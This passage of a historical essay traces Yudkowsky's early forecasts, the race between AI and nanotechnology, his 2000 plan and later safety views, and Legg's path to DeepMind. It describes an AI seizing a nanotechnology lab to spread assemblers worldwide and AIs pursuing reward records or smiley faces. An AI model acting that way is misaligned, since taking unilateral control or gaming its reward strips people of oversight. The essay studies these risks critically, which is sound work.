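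The nanotechnology date matters far more, and it began, like the dates for AI, as a line on a graph. Ben Garfinkel, a critic of Yudkowsky's forecasts, quotes the passage in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. It comes from an essay that Yudkowsky last revised when he was about twenty. Yudkowsky wrote that a graph of the smallest size of material people can manipulate reaches single atoms in about 2035. He was quoting from memory because the web page with the graph had vanished. He then set this projection aside because researchers had built the scanning tunnelling microscope, spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms and, most recently, used a fine probe to form bonds between atoms. He believed that Drexler's rough estimate was now 2013, and his own guess was "no later than 2010".

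The choice among these dates decides whether there is a deadline at all:

| Basis for the nanotechnology date | Year | How much sooner than 2020 AI must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in the size of manipulable matter | About 2035 | No sooner: AI comes first by 15 years |
| Drexler, in *Wired*, in 1995 | 2015 | 5 years |
| Drexler's later figure, as Yudkowsky recalled it | 2013 | 7 years |
| Yudkowsky's original even-odds year | 2012 | 8 years |
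| Yudkowsky's revised even-odds year | 2010 or earlier | 10 years or more |
| Yudkowsky's fear elsewhere in the plan | About 2005 | 15 years |

The trend line alone implies that AI would win the race without anyone's help. The plan's urgency depends on the 25 years that Yudkowsky subtracted from the trend's date because of laboratory news.

He had some reason to adjust it, since a laboratory could already place single atoms, which the trend in size did not predict until 2035. But placing a few atoms is a long way from building a machine that builds machines. In the same passage, Yudkowsky imagined that 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology overnight. He meant this to show how close nanotechnology was, but it also implies that the missing piece was a design. The size of the matter people can manipulate is a poor guide to when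 someone will find that design, just as the price of computation is a poor guide to when someone will understand intelligence.

Specialists expected nanotechnology later than Yudkowsky did. In 2005 a group of them wrote in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years and that there was not much time. Their outer limit, 2015, was the year Drexler had named a decade earlier. They declined to guess when human-level AI would come, so they could not say which would be first. Both their date and Yudkowsky's were wrong, since machines of the kind Drexler proposed still do not exist.

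In principle, Yudkowsky would choose between actions by multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value, adding up the results for each action, and taking the action with the highest total. In his example, one action leads to a 30 percent chance of "nanowar" and a 50 percent chance of a Singularity, while another leads to 20 percent and 45 percent. If all other futures count as zero, the second action is better whenever the loss from nanowar is more than half the gain from a Singularity. He said he had never done the arithmetic for a real decision, because estimates correct to within a factor of ten were usually enough. But he wrote that this kind of reasoning was the wrong tool if small changes in the model reversed the advice. Moving the nanotechnology date from 2010 to 2020 would remove most of the need to speed up AI, yet it is not a large change for a technology that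 nobody had built, and his own curve allowed for it.

### What would happen after nanotechnology

Yudkowsky treated the expected date of nanotechnology as a deadline because he was sure that disaster would follow soon afterwards. In March 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of surviving, "probably less", in a message that den Otter quoted on the list on 25 March. His most realistic dates were 2020 for a seed AI and before 2015 for a nanotechnological war. His earliest date for the war was 2003, and his most optimistic estimate for completing his own planned AI, Elisson, was 2006.

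The war comes before the AI whether one compares the realistic dates or the earliest ones. Humanity survives only if an early date for AI is combined with a later one for war, such as AI in 2006 and war in 2014. Yudkowsky gave no calculation for the 30 percent, which is best read as his impression of how likely such a combination was.

He expected disaster soon after nanotechnology arrived because he thought people would build weapons before any defence or refuge. In the exchange about uploading, he used a second clock, "NRNS", that starts when nanotechnology arrives. He estimated that military "attack goo", made of tiny destructive machines, would take three months. Spaceships would take six months, shields against runaway self-copying machines a year, a lunar colony two years and uploading four. He thought no shield would ever stop attack goo. If the weapons took three years instead of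 three months, spaceships, shields and a lunar colony would all come first. The deadline therefore depended on guesses about the order of events within a couple of years, when those events were still roughly a decade away.

Den Otter argued that if nanotechnology came in 2015 and was as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed, uploading should be possible by about 2020, which is close to the 2019 date from Yudkowsky's second clock. They disagreed about whether anyone would live through the years between nanotechnology and uploading. Den Otter thought nanotechnology was fairly dumb, so people could avoid it by moving to space. Yudkowsky predicted that the United States government would confiscate the first working nanotechnology unless its inventors hid it, and that the outcome would be a dictatorship or a war.

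In the plan he was less certain about the details. He found it difficult to visualise "the specific descent into chaos", and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or what each would make possible. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that helped keep the Cold War from turning into a nuclear war, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. That is a serious reason to worry about such weapons, but it does not show that a war would begin within months.

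The plan also covered the case in which nanotechnology came first, so even Yudkowsky did not treat its arrival as the end of all hope. He proposed designing self-sustaining survival stations in advance and launching them as soon as the technology allowed. He also proposed designing, but not running, a crude "brute-force" seed AI that would make up for its lack of intelligence with the enormous speed of computers built by nanotechnology. He considered this the most effective strategy for that case, because such computers would probably be among nanotechnology's first products. An AI that arrived shortly after nanotechnology might therefore still help. Missing the deadline would be final only if humanity went extinct. If a nuclear war set civilisation back by ten or fifty years, he expected the survivors to face the same contest again, and he wanted to preserve knowledge of AI for them.

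### Superweapons and superintelligence

Yudkowsky called this contest "the race between superweapons and superintelligence", a phrase he borrowed from Mitchell Porter. In the essay that Garfinkel reproduced, Yudkowsky argued that civilisation will keep changing until it either creates superintelligence or destroys itself, because only those two outcomes are stable. This argument does not depend on a date, and he pointed out that it would hold equally well if the matter took a million years to settle. He expected it to be settled soon because of the nanotechnology forecast.

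This race between technologies called for different behaviour from a race between teams. Nobody working on nanotechnology was trying to beat AI, and anyone who sped up AI was on the same side. This was one reason an open-source project made sense, since one group's progress would help all the others. Den Otter suggested that the race was too important for good sportsmanship and that Yudkowsky should act against nanotechnology. Yudkowsky answered that killing his own role model, evidently Drexler, would remove the most careful person in the field and invite attacks on AI researchers. In the plan, he also warned people who preferred uploading not to sabotage AI, because infighting would delay both and make a nanotechnological war more likely.

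Shulman (2011), a researcher at the Singularity Institute, discussed an arms race between states in which a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage. He contrasted it with the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that humanity might choose to restrict or slow AI to reduce the risk. States in an arms race could all gain by slowing down together if they trusted one another to do it. In Yudkowsky's race between AI and nanotechnology, an agreement to slow only AI would let nanotechnology arrive first.

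People were already mixing up the two kinds of race in 1999. In the September exchange about quantum computers, another list member, Billy Brown, worried that AI might be easy to build and that a "misguided band" of enthusiasts for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would build the first one. Anyone who shares that worry has reason both to beat other AI projects and not to help them.

The technologies were also hard to treat separately, because progress in one could speed up another. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, had debated whether AI or nanotechnology would come first since its first conference. According to the institute's *nanotech and ai*, Drexler had expected automated design systems, with or without human-level intelligence, to produce nanosystems too complex for people to design unaided. If so, better AI would bring nanotechnology closer. Yudkowsky planned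 to start an industry that made AI a powerful tool for writing software, and some of that software would presumably have helped design nanosystems. His plan might therefore have brought the nanotechnology deadline forward along with the target date. CRNS dates could not account for this, because each one assumed that the other technologies had not yet made a difference.

### Other things to lose

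Den Otter drew the opposite conclusion from the same dates because he feared a different loss. He wanted to become superhuman himself, and would rather have no Singularity than live at the mercy of minds that had become superhuman first. He saw the arrival of AI as the disaster, so uploading had to come first. By Yudkowsky's figures, the earliest a person could become the first superhuman mind was 2025, and 2040 was more realistic. Den Otter therefore concluded that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity. Yudkowsky replied the same day that delay would greatly increase the chance of "a killing war", and that at most one person could get what den Otter wanted.

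Kurzweil's dates matter to anyone who hopes to live long enough to benefit from the Singularity, which he expected to let people live as long as they choose. He was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. For someone who shares his beliefs, the deadline is their own death, and it makes sense to stay healthy as well as to hope for fast progress. That deadline varies from person to person, and someone born in 1990 can wait decades longer than Kurzweil can.

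Kurzweil does not quite accept that death is a strict deadline for benefiting from the Singularity. The chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) opens with his plan to bring back his father. He has kept fifty boxes of letters, music, bills and other papers, which he wants to feed to an AI along with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father. If this worked, people who died before the Singularity could still benefit from it. But some of those memories are lost each time someone who knew his father dies, and Kurzweil is one of those people. This gives him a personal stake in an early date, which does not make 2029 or 2045 wrong but is a reason to check the calculation with extra care.

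Yudkowsky later treated the arrival of AI as the deadline for making it safe. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, he imagined an island where well-paid researchers could work on general AI without publishing results that would bring the end of the world closer. They would still be "working to an unknown deadline", because he saw no law that could delay AI for very long. Faster progress in AI helped to meet the deadline in the plan of 2000, but under this later view it brings the deadline nearer.

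### 2010 without nanotechnology

Garfinkel believed that the nanotechnology forecast was a substantial part of the case for founding the Singularity Institute. He had deliberately picked examples that reflected badly on Yudkowsky, and he thought there was about a 50 percent chance that he would want to correct something in his post. But the plan's opening section supports him on this point. Yudkowsky wrote there, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology."

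Without nanotechnology, the plan still has AI due in 2020 at the current rate, but nothing else in the CRNS table is a reason to want it by 2010. A similar forecast without that deadline appears in *Nanotechnology*, an earlier message written in November 1996 to recommend Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity*. It started from computers that performed 10¹² operations per second and a brain that performed 10¹⁷. Closing that gap takes 16.6 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each, which leads to 2021. Three more years of ever-shorter doublings lead to a Singularity in 2024, which the writer rounded to about 2025. The writer expected merely human intelligence to be long out of date before nanotechnology became familiar, so nanotechnology set no deadline for AI, and the message offered the date as something the recipient might like to know.

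Other dangers would remain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reviewing Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity Is Far*, saw human progress as a few fragile victories over malice, stupidity and greed, and feared that a collapse this time might leave no survivors to start again. Someone who agrees with him and thinks a superintelligence would end the danger has a reason to want one early, but a much weaker reason than the one in the plan. If the risk of a fatal catastrophe were 1 percent a year, getting AI in 2010 instead of 2020 would avoid a little under a 10 percent chance of disaster, or about one percentage point per year. On Yudkowsky's revised nanotechnology curve, each year of delay between 2005 and 2013 added six to eleven percentage points to the chance of being too late.

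A steady risk of this kind also gives no reason to aim for a particular year. Finishing in 2009 is slightly better than finishing in 2010, which is slightly better than finishing in 2011, and a year's delay for careful testing adds about one percentage point of risk.

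## The argument for building AI quickly

In the plan of 2000, Yudkowsky argued that people had a chance of beating the nanotechnology deadline and would be better off if they did. He defined success as the existence of "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe", and failure as any event that killed all intelligent life in the Solar System. His case for building AI as fast as possible comes down to four claims:

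- Nanotechnology will probably arrive by about 2010, and a war fought with it could kill everyone.
- Only a superintelligence could dependably prevent such a war.
- Almost any superintelligence would do so, and would treat people well afterwards.
- A determined effort could bring AI forward from about 2020 to 2010 or earlier.

Anyone who accepts all four should hurry, even at considerable risk. Suppose that without AI the war has a 70 percent chance of killing everyone, and that an AI built in time removes the danger. An AI with a 40 percent chance of treating people well gives humanity better odds than the 30 percent chance of surviving without it. If the war had only a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the AI would have to be more than 90 percent likely to treat people well. Yudkowsky thought the war so likely to be fatal that people should not be "picky, at all" about the kind of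 Singularity they got.

### Internet time

Yudkowsky wanted AI to grow as fast as the World Wide Web, at the pace people then called "Internet time". He doubted that a private effort could manage this, because he thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget. Under his plan, a small team would write the core of the AI, called Aicore, and an industry would build the rest. The team would publish Aicore's source code for anyone to use and improve, as programmers did with the Linux operating system.

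That industry would need a product long before anyone had built a mind, so Yudkowsky proposed a programming assistant. He wrote that people have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so a programmer works like a blind painter filling in a picture pixel by pixel. An AI that specialised in source code could find bugs and make software cheaper to develop. Firms would gladly pay for this, since by his figure information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States. Each improvement would also bring the AI closer to rewriting its own code.

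He considered starting a company but decided it would take too long. A start-up had a 90 percent chance of failing, and investors would probably insist on keeping the code secret, which would leave the project with ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers. By the time the company went public and could begin the real work, he predicted, "the planet will probably have fried".

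Yudkowsky estimated that the institute needed about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available to last three years. This would pay for two programmers. He thought a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity with unlimited time, but he wanted between $100 million and $1 billion to have a chance of beating the nanotechnology deadline.

The comparison with the Web is weakest at the plan's most important step, finding a working design. The Web spread quickly because its basic protocols already worked, whereas Aicore was still an idea. Yudkowsky thought the best existing example of a seed AI was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in game-playing and chip design, but its source code was not available. Volunteers can test and extend a working design, but someone has to find it first, and Yudkowsky thought this would take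 more genius than any single breakthrough in history. He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's estimate that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects", of which money can reliably buy only the last.

### A private team and a date of 2008

Within about a year, Yudkowsky's plan relied on a small private team instead of an open-source industry, because he had come to think that a seed AI might need far fewer resources than he had supposed. He kept the open-source approach as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

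Yudkowsky also expected the Singularity sooner than he once had. On 17 January 2001 he replied to Jim Fehlinger, who remembered him giving the date as 2035, then 2025, and now 2008. Yudkowsky said that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late. His main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers linked together. He had previously pictured the whole human race connecting its computers to build it.

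Yudkowsky had also lowered his estimate of the computation a mind needs. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a great deal in parallel to work quickly. A computer that ran at 200 steps a second would need massive parallelism just to run a spreadsheet. He concluded that much of the brain's processing power only makes up for its slow parts, and that a fast chip could do the same work with 1,000 to 10,000 times less. His earlier estimate had been 10¹⁷ operations per second, available in 2025. Cutting it by that much saves ten to thirteen doublings, or 15 to 20 years at 18 months each, and moves the date to between 2005 and 2010. The argument rests on an analogy with spreadsheets, and he had no measurement of how much of the brain's work a faster chip could skip.

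His remaining reasons had less to do with when AI would arrive. Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI had advanced somewhat faster. Faster progress in nanotechnology left less time to build a seed AI but did not make one easier to write. Yudkowsky had also stopped asking how absurd it was to expect a state pension and started asking when he needed to act to be ahead of the Singularity. Someone asking that should choose an early date from the range to avoid acting too late, so the year 2008 combined a forecast with a safety margin.

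Samantha Atkins, another participant in the discussion, asked where she could find the design, the funding and the staff. Yudkowsky answered the next day that he had said only that he thought he knew how to do it. The institute still had to obtain tax-exempt status, make the design detailed enough for engineers to start work, raise money and hire the engineers. He didn't say how long these steps would take, although a date seven years away depended on them.

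The 2008 date also predated the reasons given for it. In October 1999, Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, described a timeline he hoped for, in which the institute starts a seed AI on 8 January 2008 using all the spare computing power on the planet. He may have picked the year to suit the title, since a hundred months from then ended in February 2008. Fifteen months later, in 2001, the year was still 2008, although it was now an expectation rather than a hope, and the required hardware had shrunk from all the world's idle computers to a single cluster.

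### Protection from nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was already planning to build AI for a different reason when he began to fear nanotechnology. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a childhood spent reading the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, who defended technology against people who predicted famine and exhausted resources. Yudkowsky grew up thinking that individuals could die but that the future was safe. In 1997 or 1998 he joined a debate in which other enthusiasts claimed that defending against nanotechnology would be easy, perhaps with unassailable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. By the end he had noticed that humanity might not survive, and he decided that people had to go "full steam ahead on AI" to develop it before nanotechnology.

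A plan can be right even if its author found the best reason for it late. But he had not asked what he would have chosen if he had known about the danger from the start.

In the comments on the post, Lara Foster asked why extinction by nanotechnology should be inevitable. She thought it much more likely that some device would first poison a water supply and kill several thousand people, and that governments would then regulate the technology heavily. Zubon replied that a machine that copied itself every six minutes would become about a thousand machines in an hour and a billion in three, which leaves little time for regulation. Nick Tarleton thought such an accident was less likely than a war made possible by self-copying factories. Foster's argument is weaker against the risk of war, because governments that restrict civilian nanotechnology might still use it to make weapons.

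Yudkowsky's timeline of October 1999 gives the clearest account of how a superintelligence would prevent the war. An hour after its breakthrough, the AI takes control of a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement and uses it to make an assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom. An hour later, copies of the assembler have spread through the atmosphere. The Singularity happens worldwide at two in the afternoon, leaving people "No time to panic."

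In this account, the AI protects people from nanotechnology by getting it first. A single power still ends up with self-copying machines that nobody else can resist, which is close to the outcome Yudkowsky feared if a government got them. The plan therefore rescues people only if the AI wishes them well.

### Superintelligence and morality

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky thought that any superintelligence would be moral. He later recalled that this had seemed obvious because he had used his intelligence to work out his own code of ethics, and because nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. If people are more moral than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, he reasoned, a superintelligence should be more moral still.

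Yudkowsky also had a more formal argument, which he reconstructed and refuted in 2008 in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, the argument went, every outcome is worth zero and building a superintelligence cannot be a mistake, so that possibility can be left out of the calculation. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to agree on it and need a superintelligence to find it for them. The argument treated the risk that the superintelligence might wipe out humanity in the same way. Either wiping out humanity would be right, in which case nobody should object, or nothing is right or wrong, in which case the objection has no force.

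The argument depended on Yudkowsky's assumption that a moral truth would compel any mind that discovered it. But a superintelligence could understand that people do not want to die, and that they consider it wrong to kill them, without having any goal that gives it a reason to spare them.

Bostrom had made much the same objection by December 1998. Yudkowsky (1998) quoted him in an e-mail as writing that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that he did not see why wickedness should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. Yudkowsky had already accepted that if the new minds were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem".

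In the 2000 plan, Yudkowsky nevertheless treated last-minute caution as the greater threat. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which the seed AI is almost ready to run when the institute's board of directors loses its nerve or demands "unworkable Asimov Laws". He wanted whoever knew most about the AI to decide how to program it, and he proposed contracts that would let the engineers leave with the code if the board interfered. A person who understood the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal", he wrote, "and that's enough for me". This arrangement offers some protection against an engineer who wants to destroy the world, but none against one who believes, as Yudkowsky had, that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be good.

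### Yudkowsky changes his mind

The change came in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky treated whether an AI would benefit the world as a separate question from how to create one, and described design features meant to make it benevolent. He still did not slow down. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dated the decisive moment to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He had written careful arguments for continuing at full speed and claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental mistake, but that possibility had never felt real to him.

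Yudkowsky decided to stop and to admit that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. He thought this was hard to say because researchers in the field respected people who had code, or who would start writing it as soon as they were funded. His view of money had also changed. In the 2000 plan he had hoped for as much as a billion dollars, but when a commenter asked in 2008 whether $100 billion a year would get AI research anywhere, he answered that it "could slow down progress quite a bit".

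By 2004, Yudkowsky regarded almost any superintelligence as fatal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he explained that a safe AI must keep the same goal while it rewrites itself, and that this goal must not lead it to wipe out humanity. He considered the second requirement harder. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. An AI whose programmers press a reward button when it pleases them might fill the Solar System with ever larger records of its own reward. In both cases the AI does exactly what its goal specifies, and more intelligence only makes it better at doing so.

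Yudkowsky had once used Moore's law to estimate when the Singularity would arrive. He now thought each doubling of computing power made it easier for somebody to produce a self-improving AI by trial and error, without understanding it, while "More computing power helps not at all on FAI" (Friendly AI). He still wanted to finish before anyone else did, but the theory of how to make an AI safe now had to come first.

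Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought this strategy would fail. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post about his change of mind, Legg wrote that solving the safety problem would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad abilities like a person's), so a small group that insisted on solving it first would come second and have no effect on the future. He also expected people who worked on safety without a concrete design to miss important things. His own aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". Vladimir Nesov replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know your plan leads to a good outcome.

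A calculation with invented numbers shows what they disagreed about. If a rival's AI would certainly be fatal, a team's chance of saving the world is its chance of finishing first multiplied by the chance that its AI is safe. Suppose a hurried team has a 50 percent chance of finishing first, while a careful team has a 5 percent chance of finishing first and a 50 percent chance that its AI is safe. The careful team saves the world 2.5 percent of the time. Hurrying is worse if the hurried team's AI has a 2 percent chance of being safe, because that team then succeeds 1 percent of the time, but better if the chance is 20 percent, because it then succeeds 10 percent of the time.

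Yudkowsky thought safe designs were so rare that a hurried team would almost certainly miss them, while Legg thought partial safety was worth having. Neither could measure the chance they disagreed about. Carl Shulman commented that it is "not wrong" to reduce precautions because a rival is more reckless, but that people go wrong when they apply the argument in a biased way. That danger is considerable, since any team can use the argument to justify what it already wanted to do. The argument also assumes that the teams cannot cooperate. A later commenter pointed out that a group that had solved the safety problem could combine its results with the work of whoever had built the AI.

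### What a delay costs

People who do not fear nanotechnology may still object to waiting, because delay postpones the enormous benefits a good superintelligence would bring. Bostrom estimated the loss from delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposed that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power 10⁴² operations per second, and that 10¹⁷ are enough to run a human mind, the upper figure in his 1998 paper. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ lives, which he rounded to 10²⁹ a second. If the inhabitants are biological people and each star supports only ten billion of them, the loss is still tens of trillions of lives a second.

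Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. A civilisation that would otherwise last for one billion years loses 1 percent of its future if it starts ten million years late, and all of it if it goes extinct. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years.

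The conclusion depends on assuming that a happy life that never begins is as great a loss as one cut short, and that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. Many people reject the first assumption. They think it matters to make existing people happy, but that nobody is harmed by never existing. Bostrom accepted that speed matters more on this view. In 2003 about 55 million of the world's 6.3 billion people died, or just under 1 percent. If AI could end death, nearly 1 percent of the people alive would die during a year's delay, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only a little over a year.

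The figure of ten million years also excludes other dangers that might strike in the meantime. Each year of waiting adds to the risk from those dangers, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more. Bostrom's argument supports a delay only if it makes the AI safer.

### Goertzel, Legg and DeepMind

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, took the dangers of AI seriously but continued to favour building it soon. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, described two main options. One was an "AI Big Brother", a stable dictator that keeps the peace and stops anyone from creating dangerous technologies. The other was an "AI Buddha", which would improve itself without limit while promoting happiness, growth and choice. He tentatively preferred the AI Buddha, but thought that people would understand the risks of either only after much more research, mostly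 with "primitive" AIs that would still be far more advanced than any that existed at the time. On this view, safety research cannot come first because it needs to study systems that nobody has built yet.

Goertzel was also unsure how much present choices matter. Different paths might lead to very different futures, or they might all lead to the same one. In that second case, almost any superintelligence would do, and the only choice would be whether to build one at all. He said he had no idea how to assign probabilities to these possibilities. A cautious person would have to plan as if choices matter, because if they don't, the care is wasted but does little harm.

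Goertzel's proposed goals show how hard it is to choose goals for an AI. He recognised that an AI that maximised only happiness and growth would probably not keep humanity around, so he added freedom of choice. But when two beings want incompatible things, his principle favours the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. A superintelligence that could use the Earth's resources to make happier and more complex minds might therefore be entitled to overrule the people living there.

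In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". He estimated that a serious and well-funded effort would take ten years, so 2016 was a target rather than a forecast. As in the plan of 2000, the idea was that people could make AI arrive sooner by working on it, but Goertzel did not rely on the prospect of a nanotechnological war to justify the effort.

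Legg had worked at Goertzel's start-up, Webmind, around 2000, and he based his own date on Kurzweil's reasoning. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had formed his expectations in about 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and the world's data would grow exponentially for decades. This growth would reward anyone who found algorithms that could use it, so he expected algorithms to improve as well. His reasoning offered an answer, though not one based on measurement, to the objection that hardware trends don't predict progress in software.

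On his blog at the end of 2009, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as his average, with a 90 percent probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The average was later than the most likely year because he thought AGI could arrive much later than 2025 but not much earlier. Kurzweil's book had said 2029, close to Legg's average, but Legg had formed his views by reading Kurzweil, so his estimate provides little independent support for Kurzweil's date.

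In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI. The journalist Cade Metz writes in his book *Genius Makers* that Hassabis and Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and that Thiel invested in the company. Thiel was already a major donor to the institute, so he was now funding both research on the dangers of AI and an attempt to build it.

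In a 2011 interview with Alexander Kruel, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered disease close behind. Starting a company to build AI was still consistent with what he had told Yudkowsky in 2008. If the first powerful AGI is the one that matters, and it will arrive in about 2028 whatever cautious people do, then someone who wants it to be safe has a reason to help build it.

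## The argument that institutions were too slow

Someone who accepts a deadline can rule out many kinds of action without asking how good they are. Every measure has a lead time, the delay between its start and its first effect. If that delay is longer than the time left, the measure won't help in time. Planting trees as a windbreak won't help an apple grower who expects frost in three weeks, even if the trees would later protect the orchard for decades.

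In 2000 Yudkowsky thought five to ten years were left. He applied this time limit most explicitly to patents. A US patent lasts twenty years, and Yudkowsky wrote that if a company patented an algorithm that every mind needs, "we'll hit the nanowar deadline before the patent expires". Even a five-year patent would have been too long for him.

Universities and governments look slow beside a deadline of 2005 or 2010. An American doctorate takes about six years, so a student who started in 2000 would have finished around 2006. Treaties can take much longer. Disarmament negotiators in Geneva took up biological and chemical weapons in 1968. The ban on biological weapons came into force in 1975 and the ban on chemical weapons in 1997. If the talks had begun in 2000 and taken as long, the treaties would have come into force in 2007 and 2029.

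Changes in public opinion are harder to time. In 1993 Vinge wrote that new ideas had once taken decades to spread into the wider culture and now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might be losing his imagination with age. At that speed, a writer who started in 2000 could have made the dangers of AI widely known by 2002, but it can take years more for enough people to care about a danger to change a law.

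The rule also applies to the AI project itself. Yudkowsky did not expect his software to have many users for at least four years, and he hoped to do the rest of the work in the following six. The ten-year total just meets the 2010 target but misses 2005, the date he preferred. He admitted that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was "a touch unrealistic", and called all his development times wild guesses. Past treaties provide some evidence of how long a treaty takes, but nobody had ever built a seed AI, so there was no record to show that building one would be quicker.

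### Politics and universities in the plan of 2000

Yudkowsky's rule for politics was "Don't meddle." He based it on what he called Clemmensen's Law, the idea that existing society is good enough to produce a Singularity. Modest reforms would hardly change the date, and radical ones would probably delay it because of the upheaval, even if they led to a better system. He therefore told Singularitarians not to get sidetracked into politics or sociology, "no matter how great the enthusiasm or indignation".

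He expected little from academic AI. He thought the field still suffered from theories researchers had adopted in the 1950s, when they needed to believe that very simple programs were intelligent. Cognitive scientists and programmers, he thought, were more likely to have the right talents. He allowed that university AI departments might have a few geniuses, but he was not sure telling them about the project would be worth the controversy.

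He wrote that the easiest path to the Singularity would include rich supporters in Silicon Valley and "no interference from politicians". He doubted that the project could stay out of sight for long, because someone else would spread the idea if Singularitarians did not. He thought the United States was unlikely to ban AI research completely unless the Singularity became a major public issue, and that limits on government funding or rules requiring public disclosure were more likely. He wanted Singularitarians to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed.

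In the plan, the first purpose of persuasion was to recruit helpers. Yudkowsky estimated that an article needed at least a thousand readers to produce one useful Singularitarian. At that rate, an article with 100,000 readers might bring in a hundred people, enough for a small institute but far too few to matter in a national election. He wanted to leave the general public until later, and thought it might be best if the Singularity arrived without ever becoming a question of public policy.

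He took other institutions seriously. The plan covers how to set up a tax-exempt charity, apply to foundations for grants and choose a board of directors. He estimated the initial legal costs at $1,000 to $12,000. He wanted the institute to publish its accounts, including everyone's salary, because he thought this would make donors trust it more. He also made an exception to the rule against meddling. If the institute ever had $100 million or more, he imagined it taking part in government hearings on biotechnology, with a separate organisation to lobby politicians. This suggests that he avoided politics partly because a small group could not afford it.

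### The deadline and distrust of government

Only some of Yudkowsky's reasons for avoiding institutions depend on the date. One way to identify them is to suppose that in 2000 he had learned that nanotechnology would not arrive until 2050.

He would then have worried much less about patents, because any patent granted in 2000 would expire thirty years before the deadline. Political upheaval that delayed AI by a few years would also have mattered less. But his low opinion of academic AI did not depend on the date. If university researchers were working from mistaken theories, another forty years would help only if they abandoned those theories.

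His distrust of political control would not have changed either. He considered the choice of an AI's goals an engineering question, so he did not trust a government, or even a "planetary plebiscite", with it any more than he trusted the institute's own board. He suggested his childhood might have influenced him, since in his experience "power is something that other people use to screw up your life". He also quoted his father as saying that if modern government had existed in Henry Ford's time, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry.

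Engineers may well know best how to give a machine a goal, but they cannot work out from that which goal everyone else would want it to have, and the plan was meant to affect everyone. A tight deadline makes this problem easy to overlook, because nobody could organise a worldwide vote in ten years. With fifty years to go, Yudkowsky would have had to defend leaving the public out by arguing that it would choose badly.

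His attitude to regulation rested on both the deadline and his distrust. With a 2010 deadline, a law that delayed AI by five years might have allowed a war that killed everyone. Without the deadline, the same law would have delayed AI's benefits, a real loss but a weak reason to break the law.

### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

Yudkowsky later made a more general case against relying on politics. Yudkowsky (2006) set it out in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Oxford University Press published in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. He divided strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

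- A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses to go along with it. An agreement that nobody will ever build a dangerous AI is an example.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations, but can survive some refusals.
- A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task.

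He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable. He thought majoritarian strategies could work for people who had decades to build a movement and defeat its opponents, and who would devote their lives to it, but even they would need luck. He warned that history books make success look more likely than it is, because they describe the movements that changed something and leave out the far greater number that achieved nothing.

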